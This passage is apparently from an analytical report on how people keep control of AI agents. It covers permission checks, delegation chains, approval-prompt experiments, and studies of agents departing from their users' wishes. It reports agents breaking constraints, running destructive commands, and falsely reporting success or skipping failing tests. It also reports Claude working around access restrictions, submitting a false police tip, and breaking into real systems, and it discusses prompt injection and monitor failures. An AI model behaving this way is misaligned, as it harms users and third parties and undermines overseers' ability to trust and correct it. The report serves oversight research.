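3. Listed exceptions lift some of those blocks.
4. A user's explicit request lifts the rest, but only if she has described the exact action. Asking the agent to "clean up" a project does not entitle it to overwrite the project's shared history.

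As described earlier, repeated blocks return the decision to the person.

An incident inside Anthropic shows what such a check can add to permissions. Somebody asked Claude for read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control. The check compared this action with the request and blocked it. Claude evidently had some power to assign roles, so a limit on that power might not have helped. Anthropic chose this example itself, and still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems because the check can make mistakes.

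A check of this kind looks for dangerous actions, so it would do little about the secretary agent's sixteen refusals to students. The group leader had allowed the agent to decline meetings, and each refusal was polite and easy to reverse. Limits and checks are best at preventing the worst outcomes and much weaker at steering an agent towards what its principal cares about.

### Passing authority along a chain

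Agents also delegate to other agents, often ones that other companies run. Tomašev and colleagues argue that delegating transfers authority and responsibility along with the work. In their framework, an agent that delegates part of its task should pass on only the permissions that part needs. It stays responsible for the whole task and has to check the results.

Suppose the group leader asks her secretary agent to organise a workshop with eight speakers. The secretary agent gives the travel to a travel agent, another company's AI system, which gives the hotel rooms to a third company's booking agent. The permissions might shrink like this:

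| Link | May see | May do | Spending cap | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group leader to secretary agent | Her mail and calendar | Organise the workshop | €9,000 | End of the month |
| Secretary agent to travel agent | Speakers' names, cities and dates | Book trains, flights and rooms | €6,000 | Friday |
| Travel agent to booking agent | Names and nights | Reserve rooms at two hotels | €2,000 | In one hour |

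If the booking agent malfunctions, it can waste up to €2,000 on hotel rooms, but it cannot leak the group leader's mail because it never had access to her mailbox. If each agent had instead passed on all its permissions, a company she has never heard of could read her mail and spend €9,000.

Verification runs in the opposite direction. The booking agent sends the travel agent a signed confirmation, and the travel agent checks with the hotels that the rooms exist. The travel agent then sends the secretary agent the full itinerary, the confirmation and a signed statement that it has checked the rooms. The secretary agent checks the trains and flights, because the travel agent booked those directly, but for the rooms it checks only that the travel agent has verified them and that the signatures are valid.

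Responsibility follows the same path. If the rooms are booked for the wrong week, the secretary agent's side has a claim against the travel company. The travel company cannot excuse itself by blaming the booking company, its subcontractor, but it can then seek compensation from that company. Software cannot pay damages, so in practice the claims are between the people and companies behind the agents.

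A valid signature proves who vouched for the work, but not that the work is right. Suppose the booking agent gets one booking in twenty wrong, and the travel agent catches four out of five of these mistakes. Then one booking in a hundred reaches the secretary agent with a mistake and valid signatures. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that an outside body could certify the travel agent's checking. They also want agents to delegate only work whose result somebody can verify, and to split a task into smaller pieces until this is possible. A hotel can confirm a reservation, but a person may have to decide whether a restaurant suits these eight guests, because that is a matter of taste.

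Delegated permissions can add up to more than the delegating agent's own limit, even when each one is below it. The travel agent, whose cap is €6,000, could give the booking agent €4,000 for rooms and another agent €4,000 for flights, which would let them spend €8,000 together. Zhou and Zhang's solution is a shared record from which each agent must reserve money before spending it. The check and the reservation happen in a single step, so two agents cannot reserve the same money. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a protocol that makes such reservations against limits on both single transactions and running totals, then issues the agent a single-use credential.

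Tomašev and colleagues describe a further problem with long chains using an older management idea, the "zone of indifference", which is the range of orders employees will carry out without thinking about them. Current AI agents accept nearly any request that does not trigger a safety rule, so a small misunderstanding at the first link can reach the last without any agent questioning it. The paper proposes building agents that notice when a permitted request is ambiguous in its context, and then question it or ask a person to check.

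A person at the start of a long chain of agents also cannot reasonably be expected to audit every one. The paper therefore proposes a "liability firebreak", a point fixed in advance at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and get fresh authority from the person. With a firebreak, the group leader does not have to audit the booking agent. It resembles an escalation condition that depends on how far down the chain an agent is from her.

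The DeepMind paper only proposes this approach. It reports no experiments, and *AIP* (2026) notes that it came with no working protocol. *AIP* supplies one, with signed tokens to which each agent can add restrictions. Checking a compact token took about 0.05 milliseconds in the faster version, and the system rejected all 600 attacks in *AIP*'s own tests. These checks are fast, but they cannot show whether an agent behaves sensibly within its permissions. Wider adoption is harder to achieve. According to *AI Identity* (2026), no standard ready for general use lets every service along a chain trace an agent's authority back to the person who started it.

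Thorough verification also costs money. Tomašev and colleagues worry that safety could become a luxury good, with poorer users relying on agents whose work nobody checks, and they call for a minimum standard for everyone. The group leader faces a more basic limit because she sets only the first row of the table. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* explains that an organisation that runs every agent can control the whole system, one that shares a platform has to rely partly on agreed rules, and one whose agents deal with strangers on the open internet depends on infrastructure it does not control.

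### Showing others whom an agent acts for

The hotel also needs to know whether the booking agent has authority to book. South and colleagues propose that third parties should be able to verify that they are dealing with an AI agent, whom it acts for, and whether that person has permitted what it is trying to do. They would build this on OpenID Connect and OAuth 2.0, the protocols behind most "log in with" buttons. One token identifies the user and another identifies the agent. The user then signs a delegation token that refers to both and specifies what the agent may do. It also includes either when the permission expires or where to check whether the user has withdrawn it.

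Credentials that state an AI agent's limits let other people help enforce them. In one example, a doctor's agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with ordinary credentials. The portal treats it like a doctor and gives it a complete patient record, including a video assessment by a specialist. The agent can process only text, so it ignores the video, and the doctor overlooks its standard warning that it may not have used everything. If the agent's credentials had stated that it could process only text, the portal could have asked a person to review the video.

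*Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes further conditions a delegation could include, such as a maximum number of links or the approval of several principals. For example, the group leader might allow at most two links beyond her secretary agent.

Official standards are at an early stage. In its February 2026 concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was still asking basic questions, such as whether an agent's identity should last longer than its task. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, and a demonstration project is planned.

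Authenticated delegation makes it much easier to find the person who should answer for an agent, but it does not show that the agent follows that person's reasons. If the secretary agent turned a student away, the student could verify that it acted for the group leader and had permission to decline, but not whether the group leader would have declined.

### An operator who kept the last decision

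*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes an operator who worked largely in the way this view recommends. She had no formal training in software engineering but used coding agents to build a note-taking, scheduling and payroll platform for a healthcare practice. Ferris and Bonilla interviewed her twice and compared her account with six months of project records.

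She could not realistically read the code line by line. One agent wrote it, and a second reviewed it without having seen the first one's conversation. Changes then went to a private staging copy where she could try them. The agents could also propose lessons for a rulebook that the coding agent reread at the start of every session. She alone decided what became a permanent part of the project's instructions and what entered production. The agents had no access to production data.

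Several of her automated checks were faulty. Some backup monitors confirmed that steps in the backup process had happened, but not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running without reporting a failure. One report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that returned a result, so if 10 of 100 checks never ran and the other 90 passed, it would show 100%. In the worst incident, a monitor classified legitimate long-running work as a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the practice's operations.

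She responded by having failures recreated to see whether the relevant check would catch them. She told the interviewers, "I don't trust a test just because it passes." Ferris and Bonilla later compared her checks with four outside sources on security, which she had not consulted when building them, and found that the checks covered 69 of 84 items.

The case suggests that a person can keep control of work beyond her own ability by making a few decisions herself and restricting what agents can access. It gives less support to the idea that she can leave the rest to automated checks. She still had to know whether each check had run and what it had observed, and to make sure that a mistaken check could not do damage by itself. The case also involved only one operator and no comparison group, so it is unknown whether her method led to fewer defects. The agents that reviewed the code came from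 the same family of models as the one that wrote it, and may have missed the same kinds of errors.

### Who writes the rules

If an automated check decides which actions go ahead, whoever writes its rules has much of the control, and that is often the vendor. When Claude Code's auto mode came out in March 2026, for example, Willison printed its default rules. They blocked the agent from sending code straight to a project's main branch, because doing so bypasses review by colleagues. By October, Anthropic's documentation listed this action as allowed by default, so the agent had more freedom even if its user had changed nothing. The vendor can also restrict an agent more than its user has chosen to. Auto mode ignores standing permissions that would let an agent run almost any command, even if the user wrote them herself, until she switches to another mode.

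Defenders of this view reply that principals can inspect the rules and change them. Claude Code's users can print the full list, add to it, replace it or restore the original. They can also review recent blocks and require a permission prompt before particular actions. Employers can add rules that their staff cannot delete. Since the rules are in prose, the group leader could read them without knowing how to program.

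This answer has merit, but using these powers takes work. A user who keeps the built-in rules also accepts any changes the vendor later makes to them. If she replaces a list with her own, she loses its built-in protections unless she copies them over, and she no longer receives updates to that list. Anthropic's Claude Code can draft part of the configuration from her project and recent commands. She must accept or reject the whole draft, though she can edit it afterwards, so the vendor's software may end up writing even her customised rules.

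The comparison with a company's owner is weakest here because the owner's auditors are supposed to be independent of the people they audit, whereas Anthropic makes both Claude Code and the program that checks it. A principal who cannot change this can at least save a copy of the default rules and compare it with the current list after each update.

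## Whether people or automated checks catch more dangerous actions

Anthropic justified making its automated check the default in Claude Code with an experiment in which the check caught far more dangerous commands than people did. By November 2026, interactive sessions on every plan started with the check on, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). The experiment is strong evidence against asking people to approve one command after another. It is much weaker evidence about how well they review plans or rare, important decisions.

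### The August 2026 experiment

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed. Anthropic then compared the testers' decisions with those of the automated check on the same commands.

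The testers refused the command 143 times (13.6%), while the check blocked it 937 times (89.0%). Anthropic also reports how often the person and the check disagreed, and the remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person refused it** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Person approved it** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

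Requiring approval from both the person and the check would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands (89.6%), which is 0.6 percentage points more than the check alone. Even an inattentive reviewer might have added more, since refusing 13.6% of the 116 commands that the check allowed would have caught about 16 of them, and the testers caught 6. Commands that got past the check also tended to get past people, which makes a person answering prompts a poor backup.

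Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue may explain the decline, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to approve commands from the start. Even testers who had barely begun approved about five in six dangerous commands, so fatigue from earlier prompts in the session cannot explain most of the misses.

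### How far the result applies to real work

The testers had little to lose. Programmers have more reason to read a command that would delete their own work than one that affects a project they are paid to work on and will never see again. The testers may also have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do much damage. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 82% of 107 software practitioners said they were more likely to grant an agent permission in a controlled or isolated environment.

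Other features of the design favour the testers or are neutral. The testers knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful, and planting only one command avoided teaching them to look for more. But the published account does not list the commands or report how many harmless ones the testers refused. That number matters because a tester who refused everything would have caught every dangerous command but been useless as a reviewer.

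Anthropic also sells the product and benefits when customers let it run for longer, which is a reason to want an independent replication. But the gap is too large to dismiss, because real users would have to be more than six times as likely as the testers to refuse a dangerous command to match the check.

### Prompts, plans and flagged sessions

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents before starting work. The approval rate alone does not prove carelessness, because if 99% of commands were harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them. Users may also reject a harmless plan because they want the work done differently. People seem to engage with plans much more than with single commands, but these rates do not show whether they would notice a dangerous step in a plan.

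Developers' own accounts help explain the difference. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 users of coding agents about why they step in. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked (51%). Only 34% said they stepped in because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command. Users can see from a plan how the agent has understood the task, but they often can't from a command. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), a study of 19 experienced developers, found that some focused their supervision on the planning stage. Supervising the plan works only if the agent follows it, and Mitchell and colleagues point out that developers tend to assume it will.

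Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. A model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, comparable in severity to deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check.

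These percentages do not show how often either arrangement leads to harm, because flagged sessions are not a random sample. Suppose 24 of 10,000 manual sessions and 24 of 10,000 automated ones contain serious harm, and the safety systems flag all 48. They also flag harmless sessions, including many more automated ones, perhaps because a blocked command looks alarming in the log. If they flag 1,000 automated sessions and 380 manual ones in total, 2.4% of the flagged automated sessions and 6.3% of the flagged manual ones contain serious harm, even though the two arrangements are equally safe.

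Users also chose which mode to work in. Someone about to change a live system might turn on manual approval because the job is risky, and that would make manual approval look worse than it is. There could also be biases in the opposite direction. Anthropic did not publish the number of flagged sessions or the total number of sessions in each mode, so readers cannot correct for any of this.

### Where automated checks fail

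In an earlier test by Anthropic, the check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary ones. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated a vague request, such as "clean up", as consent.

The check does much worse when the request does not clearly limit what the agent may do. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the request did not specify what the agent could act on or how much risk was acceptable. The check missed 81% of the actions that went too far, partly because it does not examine edits to files inside the project, and agents often edited a file instead of running a command to get the same result. Even among the 160 actions it did examine, it missed 70% of the excessive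 ones and blocked 32% of the acceptable ones.

Ji and colleagues chose these tasks to be difficult, and they do not think their results contradict Anthropic's. They tested the version of the check available in April, and Anthropic has since given the check more information about the project it protects. After one round of such changes, its miss rate on artificial attacks by the safety company Apollo Research fell from 12% to 7%. But those attacks were meant to be harmful, whereas Ji and colleagues' tasks depended on what an ordinary user had meant. Nobody has given those ambiguous tasks to human reviewers, so it is unknown whether people would do better on them.

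Checks may also get credit for safety that comes from the agent itself. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection, in which attackers use text on a web page or in a file to try to take over the agent. None of 720 attempts succeeded against the newest Claude models with the check on. But only 0.09% succeeded on average without it, so the check had almost no successful attacks to prevent. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are better evidence of what a check can add. Attacks succeeded 19% of the time when the agent had full access and about 6% of the time under OpenAI's automatic review.

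### Independent studies of human reviewers

People did much better in an experiment by Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. Seven of the 18 actions it attempted went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or posting publicly that the user was away. Participants who decided on every action blocked about 60% of these seven.

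That is over four times the rate in Anthropic's experiment, but the tasks were very different. Yan used only 18 prompts, which described each action in plain language, and more than a third concerned something the user had not requested. Also, not every approval was a mistake. Most people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, and they may well have welcomed the offer.

A second group saw fewer prompts, because a model allowed eight of the actions and referred the other ten to the participant. The model referred all seven unrequested actions, and participants then approved 46% of them. They blocked no more than the group that decided on every action. If the model had blocked the ten actions it referred, it would have stopped all seven unrequested ones, but also three of the eleven that the task required.

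A third group wrote rules in advance for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. For each they could choose "allow", "ask" or "never". They blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions, mainly because 114 of their 140 rules were "ask". When prompted, they approved two thirds of the unrequested actions. In 24 of the 56 cases where a participant had said before the simulation that the assistant should never take an action, the participant approved it anyway when the assistant asked. Yan cannot say why this group approved more, and the simulated day had no real consequences. Participants in all three groups still reported a high degree of control, so a principal's sense of control is poor evidence of how much control she has.

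Hossain and colleagues found that a redesigned prompt cut approvals of unsafe requests from 55% to 24%. They also tested two versions in between. People approved 43% of unsafe requests when the prompt added only the exact details of the action, and 33% when it also gave the user's original restriction and a full log. Most of the improvement therefore came from the extra information, and the further drop from 33% to 24% could be due to chance. People also took longer to answer the better prompts, with a median of 33 seconds for the fullest prompt and 16 seconds for the ordinary one. At forty of the fullest prompts an hour, the group leader would spend 22 minutes of every hour answering them.

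Bad approval prompts also appear in accidents. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and human review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt had not made the effect clear. A command to run a setup script, for example, looks routine, but approving it authorises everything in the script.

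Reviewing finished work is not reliable either. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers worked with a coding agent that sometimes wrote code with a hidden defect that passed the basic tests. The programmers knew these tests did not cover everything. They found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They caught half the hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one in eleven when a correct piece of work came in between. The numbers are small, but they suggest that seeing a failure makes people more careful only briefly.

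Surveys show that developers review agents' work inconsistently. Among those who told Wu and colleagues that they carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% still often approved some type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of everyone else, a difference that could be due to chance. Knowing about the risks did not seem to make developers more careful. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without a close look, compared with 43% of those who had not.

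Salerno and colleagues found that 48% of practitioners believed they read permission requests carefully, and 77% said they looked more closely when an agent wanted to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Anthropic's testers do not seem to have taken this extra care, though people may behave differently on their own machines. Both surveys relied on volunteers describing their own habits, so they probably overstate how careful those people are.

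### What follows for the three views of control

These results narrow the view that a person should decide every consequential action, but they don't refute it. They are strong evidence against prompting people about one command after another, which few who hold the view wanted anyway. But nobody has shown that people do well when prompts are rare. Yan's participants blocked no more when they had fewer decisions to make, although 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone. Telling people what an action would do is a better-supported remedy. And if the group leader ought to end a long collaboration herself because the decision should be hers, it doesn't matter whether software is better at spotting dangerous commands.

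The plan rejections lend mild support to the view that control can come before the agent acts. Yan's results point to a risk with escalation conditions, because an agenda that mostly tells the agent to ask sends the decisions back to the permission prompt. The results don't test the whole approach, since Baum and colleagues rely on both reasons and revision, while Yan's rules covered four broad categories, gave no reasons and could not be revised after a day went badly.

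Limits and automated checks have the strongest evidence behind them, at least for clearly dangerous commands. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers some further support, from a comparison of four ways of supervising agents with 48 participants. According to *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, the choice of method affected how many problematic actions people were exposed to more than it affected their ability to correct them. That favours preventing bad actions over relying on someone to notice them. But a check that blocks 89% of clearly dangerous commands may still miss most of the cases that depend on what the user meant. None of these studies measured harms like the secretary agent's sixteen refusals to students.

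### An experiment that would separate frequent from rare review

Existing studies change several things at once. Anthropic's testers saw many prompts, in technical language, about projects that were not theirs, so their poor results could come from any of the three. A better experiment would recruit developers working on their own projects for several weeks and assign them at random to one of five arrangements:

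- a prompt for every action, showing the command;
- a prompt for every action, explaining its effect;
- a prompt only for rare, high-stakes actions, showing the command;
- a prompt only for rare, high-stakes actions, explaining its effect;
- review of a plan before work starts, with no prompts afterwards.

Late in the study, each participant would see one planted action, either as the text of a prompt or as a step in a plan, and approving it would not run anything harmful. Half the participants would see a clearly dangerous action, and the other half would see an ambiguous one, like the tasks that Ji and colleagues wrote. An automated check would assess the same actions without showing its verdict, and the researchers would also count how many harmless actions the participants and the check each refused.

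If people caught many more dangerous actions when prompts were rare, the problem would be the number of prompts. If they caught more when prompts explained an action's effect, however many prompts there were, the problem would be what the prompts say. If people caught ambiguous actions that the automated check missed, that would be a good reason to keep a person involved even where the check is better overall. Distinguishing a 20% detection rate from a 40% rate takes about 80 people per group, so testing five arrangements with two kinds of action would take roughly 800 people, fewer than Anthropic hired.

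## Whether agents keep to their principal's wishes when nobody is watching

People miss many of the bad actions that agents ask them to approve. How much this matters depends on how often an agent left alone does something its principal would object to, and on whether she can find out afterwards. It can depart from her wishes in three ways:

- It misreads the wish. The group leader asks for a light Thursday, meaning few meetings, and her secretary agent keeps every meeting but shortens it.
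- It exceeds its authority by doing something she ruled out or never allowed, usually to get the task finished. Unable to see a colleague's free hours, it logs in to his calendar with a password it found in her mail.
- It misreports what it did. It tells her that every student has an answer when two of the replies never went out.

Advance instructions can prevent many misreadings, because one more sentence would have made the group leader's meaning clear. They help less when an agent exceeds its authority, since it may be disobeying an instruction it already has. They help least with misreporting, because the group leader can tell the agent to report honestly, but if she reads only its reports, she can't tell whether it does. Misreading mostly happens because the instructions were incomplete, and overreach mostly because the agent didn't follow them, while misreporting makes both harder to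 detect.

### What developers object to

The largest body of evidence comes from programming. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, searched 20,574 sessions with coding agents for moments when a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. A language model found and classified 16,118 such episodes, about four for every five sessions, and the researchers checked samples of its work.

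The agent broke an explicit constraint in 38% of the episodes, misread the developer's intent in 27%, misreported its own work in 23%, and went beyond the scope of the task in 10%. Some episodes fall into more than one category, and others involved faulty code or a wrong diagnosis.

The causes suggest how much better instructions could help. In 44% of the misreadings, the developer had left an important gap in the request. For example, one developer asked for pagination and wanted numbered pages, but the agent built a page that scrolls endlessly. A fuller request might well have prevented these episodes, which make up about 12% of the total. But in 74% of the cases where an agent broke a constraint, it did so mainly because it did not follow an instruction it already had. Many of these cases were minor, such as ignoring a request to reuse an existing to-do list. In more severe ones, agents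 ran destructive commands without authorisation, including changes to cloud systems that put users' data at risk. The percentages are approximate, because the model's labels for causes matched those of human experts in only 72% of a sample.

Tang and colleagues could count only the departures that a developer noticed and complained about in the conversation. When an agent falsely reports success and nobody questions it, no complaint appears, so the data probably undercount misreporting more than any other kind of departure.

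### What an agent's own report leaves out

A principal who returns to a finished task usually reads the agent's closing summary first. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* compared such summaries with the logs of more than 5,000 coding sessions. A summary mentioned about one action in eleven, and a language model that saw only the summary could reconstruct roughly a fifth of the log.

Summaries are meant to leave things out, and few people would want to read about each of the roughly 65 actions in an average session. But the summaries covered about the same share of the work whether or not the session later needed human correction, so a reader can't take low coverage as a warning. Also, the further an agent had strayed from its stated plan, the more its summary tended to resemble that plan, so a principal who approved the plan may read an account of roughly what she approved instead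 of what the agent did.

The study also used a language model to check claims in the summaries against the log, in order to count the false ones. The model accepted 37 of the 63 claims that a human coder had judged unsupported, so the study draws no conclusion about how often agents misreport. Later inspections could have the same problem, because an organisation with more logs than its staff can read would probably use a similar model to check them.

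Agents sometimes make plainly false reports. For *Agents of Chaos* (2026), twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents that had email accounts and files and could run commands. In several cases, an agent reported that it had completed a task when the state of the system showed that it had not. The researchers spent much of the exercise trying to make the agents fail, and the paper presents eleven selected cases, so it shows that such reports occur but not how often.

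### Regret without error

An agent can also follow its instructions, do the work well, report it honestly and still leave its principal wishing that she had made the decision. *Assistant or Actor?* calls this delegation regret. In the study, 20 computer science undergraduates used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. Each student did five everyday tasks with it and rated each one from 1 to 5:

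| Task | Success | Trust in the agent | Wanted it to ask before acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which version of an assignment to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The students were comfortable letting the same agent search, compare and plan, but wanted to be consulted before it sent anything. In their written comments on the email, all 20 objected that the agent had sent it without showing a preview or asking for confirmation.

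The task was to write *and send* the email, so the agent disobeyed no one, although the paper describes it as acting beyond what the students would have authorised. One student admitted telling it to send the message but still wanted to check it first, explaining that "I could have wanted it to include or exclude some particular context."

With one request, this student had delegated both the writing and the decision that the result was good enough to send. People often mean to delegate only the writing, and may not notice the difference until the message has gone. The group leader might tell her agent to turn down a journalist, and remember only after it has sent a polite and accurate refusal that he is an old friend who deserved a line from her. She can easily add the missing instruction afterwards ("show me replies to people I know"), but it comes too late for this message and adds to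 her prompts.

The evidence for regret without error has several weaknesses. The email had the lowest success rating of the five tasks, so some of the discontent may have been about its quality. The researchers inferred regret from ratings and comments, and all students did the tasks in the same order. The students knew the email went to a test account, so they were probably more relaxed than if it had gone to a real professor. Eight students were also surprised that the agent had saved their schedule as a file without mentioning it, although they found the schedule useful.

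### A catalogue of failures

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts for cases where an agent carried out a task in a way its user did not expect. They excluded cases where the agent simply lacked the ability, such as failing to solve a coding problem. The posts came from eight communities and were written between January 2025 and June 2026. The researchers first read posts until they had 15 failures from each community, and drafted categories from those. A language model then searched larger samples for anything the categories missed, until it found nothing new. Finally, a classifier labelled the whole collection and found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts.

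The result is a taxonomy of 23 categories in seven groups. The examples below paraphrase users' own accounts.

| Group | Share of reported failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor use of time and resources, or stopping too early | 29.0% | An agent stuck in a loop apologised 64 times and tried to stop itself 294 times |
| Not keeping to instructions or plans | 26.8% | The user approved a plan and the agent quietly did something else |
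| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | The agent reported updating 15 files, but had left one unchanged |
| Overstepping or misjudging its autonomy | 15.7% | The user wanted advice on a text and the agent started rewriting it |
| Breaking social norms | 6.8% | The agent gave wrong answers with complete confidence |
| Exposing information | 2.5% | The agent gave out customers' names and reservation times |
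| Deceptive optimisation | 1.9% | Told to make failing tests pass, the agent marked them to be skipped |

The shares describe what people post about, and Mittal and colleagues warn against treating them as a measure of how common each failure is. Their own survey supports this warning. They showed written scenarios to 73 experienced users and asked which failures they had encountered, and the answers bore no relation to the Reddit shares. Fifteen of 17 users had encountered an agent that gave in to the user against the evidence, a failure that accounts for only 1.4% of the Reddit failures. Eleven of 17 had encountered an agent that kept running without getting anywhere, five of 17 had encountered one that bypassed a security control, and one of 14 had encountered one that exposed information.

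The failures people considered most serious tended to be the ones they expected to have the most trouble noticing, which may be the most important result for unwatched work. People considered it both serious and hard to notice when an agent bypassed a security control, took a consequential step without asking, or misreported what it had done. Few people said they had encountered an agent that bypassed security, but some of the others may not have noticed.

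The participants' remedies varied with which of the three departures they had experienced. The most common was changing the instructions, which made up 36% of the longer-term remedies from people who had experienced the failure. After an agent had overstepped its limits, though, people tended to restrict its permissions, and after it had misrepresented something, they tended to check its work themselves.

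### Unintended actions on real websites

The companies that build agents have far better records than their customers do. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of behaviour by Claude models:

- running commands on a server by exploiting a basic flaw in its software;
- submitting sensitive forms on real websites;
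- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
- using link-shortening services to get past the limits of Claude's own tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude could not complete the task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. This is a clear case of overreach, because it can happen without any misunderstanding. Anthropic judges that the cases had minimal effects. But Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that Anthropic published neither the number of cases nor the share of runs they came from, so outsiders cannot calculate a rate.

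Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5 had the job of inventing example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. One page was PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about open cases. Claude filled in the tip form as though it might have information about a murder, and submitted it.

The police knew nothing about this until Anthropic told them 81 days later, on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). They then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached investigators. If it had not been marked as spam, detectives could have spent those weeks following it up, and reviewing Claude's log afterwards would not have recovered that time.

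A log of an agent's run is useful only if someone checks the right records for the right kind of problem. Anthropic began its review in July with cybersecurity tests, looking first for incidents as severe as those it had already disclosed and later for milder ones. A reviewer searching for break-ins will miss an invented tip that an agent sent through a public form.

A search for break-ins by an AI agent can miss some of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The tests were described as simulations without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth, from January, was in a set of transcripts that the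 search had overlooked. Staff found that set in August while assembling material for METR, an outside evaluator.

After the October findings, Anthropic switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that new monitoring software reliably catches such behaviour. It also began changing how it trains Claude. Anthropic is best placed to see what Claude does unwatched, and it chose to restrict access and automate monitoring rather than promise to read its logs sooner.

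### Evidence of reliable unattended work

Complaints and incident reports show how agents fail, but a person deciding what to delegate also needs to know how often they succeed. The students rated OpenClaw's success at least 4.3 out of 5 on four of their five tasks. These were short tasks with tidy files, but people give agents tasks like these every day.

Serious harm appears to be rare in programming. Tang and colleagues found that 90.5% of the episodes took extra effort from the developer or reduced their trust, without irreversibly damaging a system. The rate of episodes fell over the study period, which ended in April 2026, but broken constraints and false reports made up a growing share of them. Agents seem to be improving fastest on problems a principal could have corrected with a clearer request or by testing the result, so a larger share of the remaining problems are ones that instructions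 do least to prevent.

After the missed break-in, Anthropic widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million for closer review by Claude, which found the four known cases and no others as serious. This is reassuring about break-ins, though a Claude model was judging the conduct of Claude models.

Anthropic's monitoring of Claude Mythos Preview supports the same conclusion. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the safety document that Anthropic issued with the model, the monitoring found that Claude circumvented a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single responses) and was clearly dishonest in fewer than 0.0002%. These rates are very low for one response, but long tasks consist of many. If one completion in 10,000 circumvented a restriction, independently of the others, a task with 1,000 completions would have about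 a 9.5% chance (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) of at least one circumvention. The true chance should be lower because 0.01% is an upper bound, unless the monitoring missed some circumventions.

Newer models also do better in situations where older ones failed. According to Security Affairs' *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm*, Anthropic replayed cybersecurity scenarios in which a Claude model had taken severely harmful actions 82% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 31% to 33% of the time. These rates are weak evidence about ordinary work, where the rate is presumably far lower, because the scenarios were chosen after a model had already gone badly wrong in them. They do show a large improvement within a single year, though much of the problem remained.

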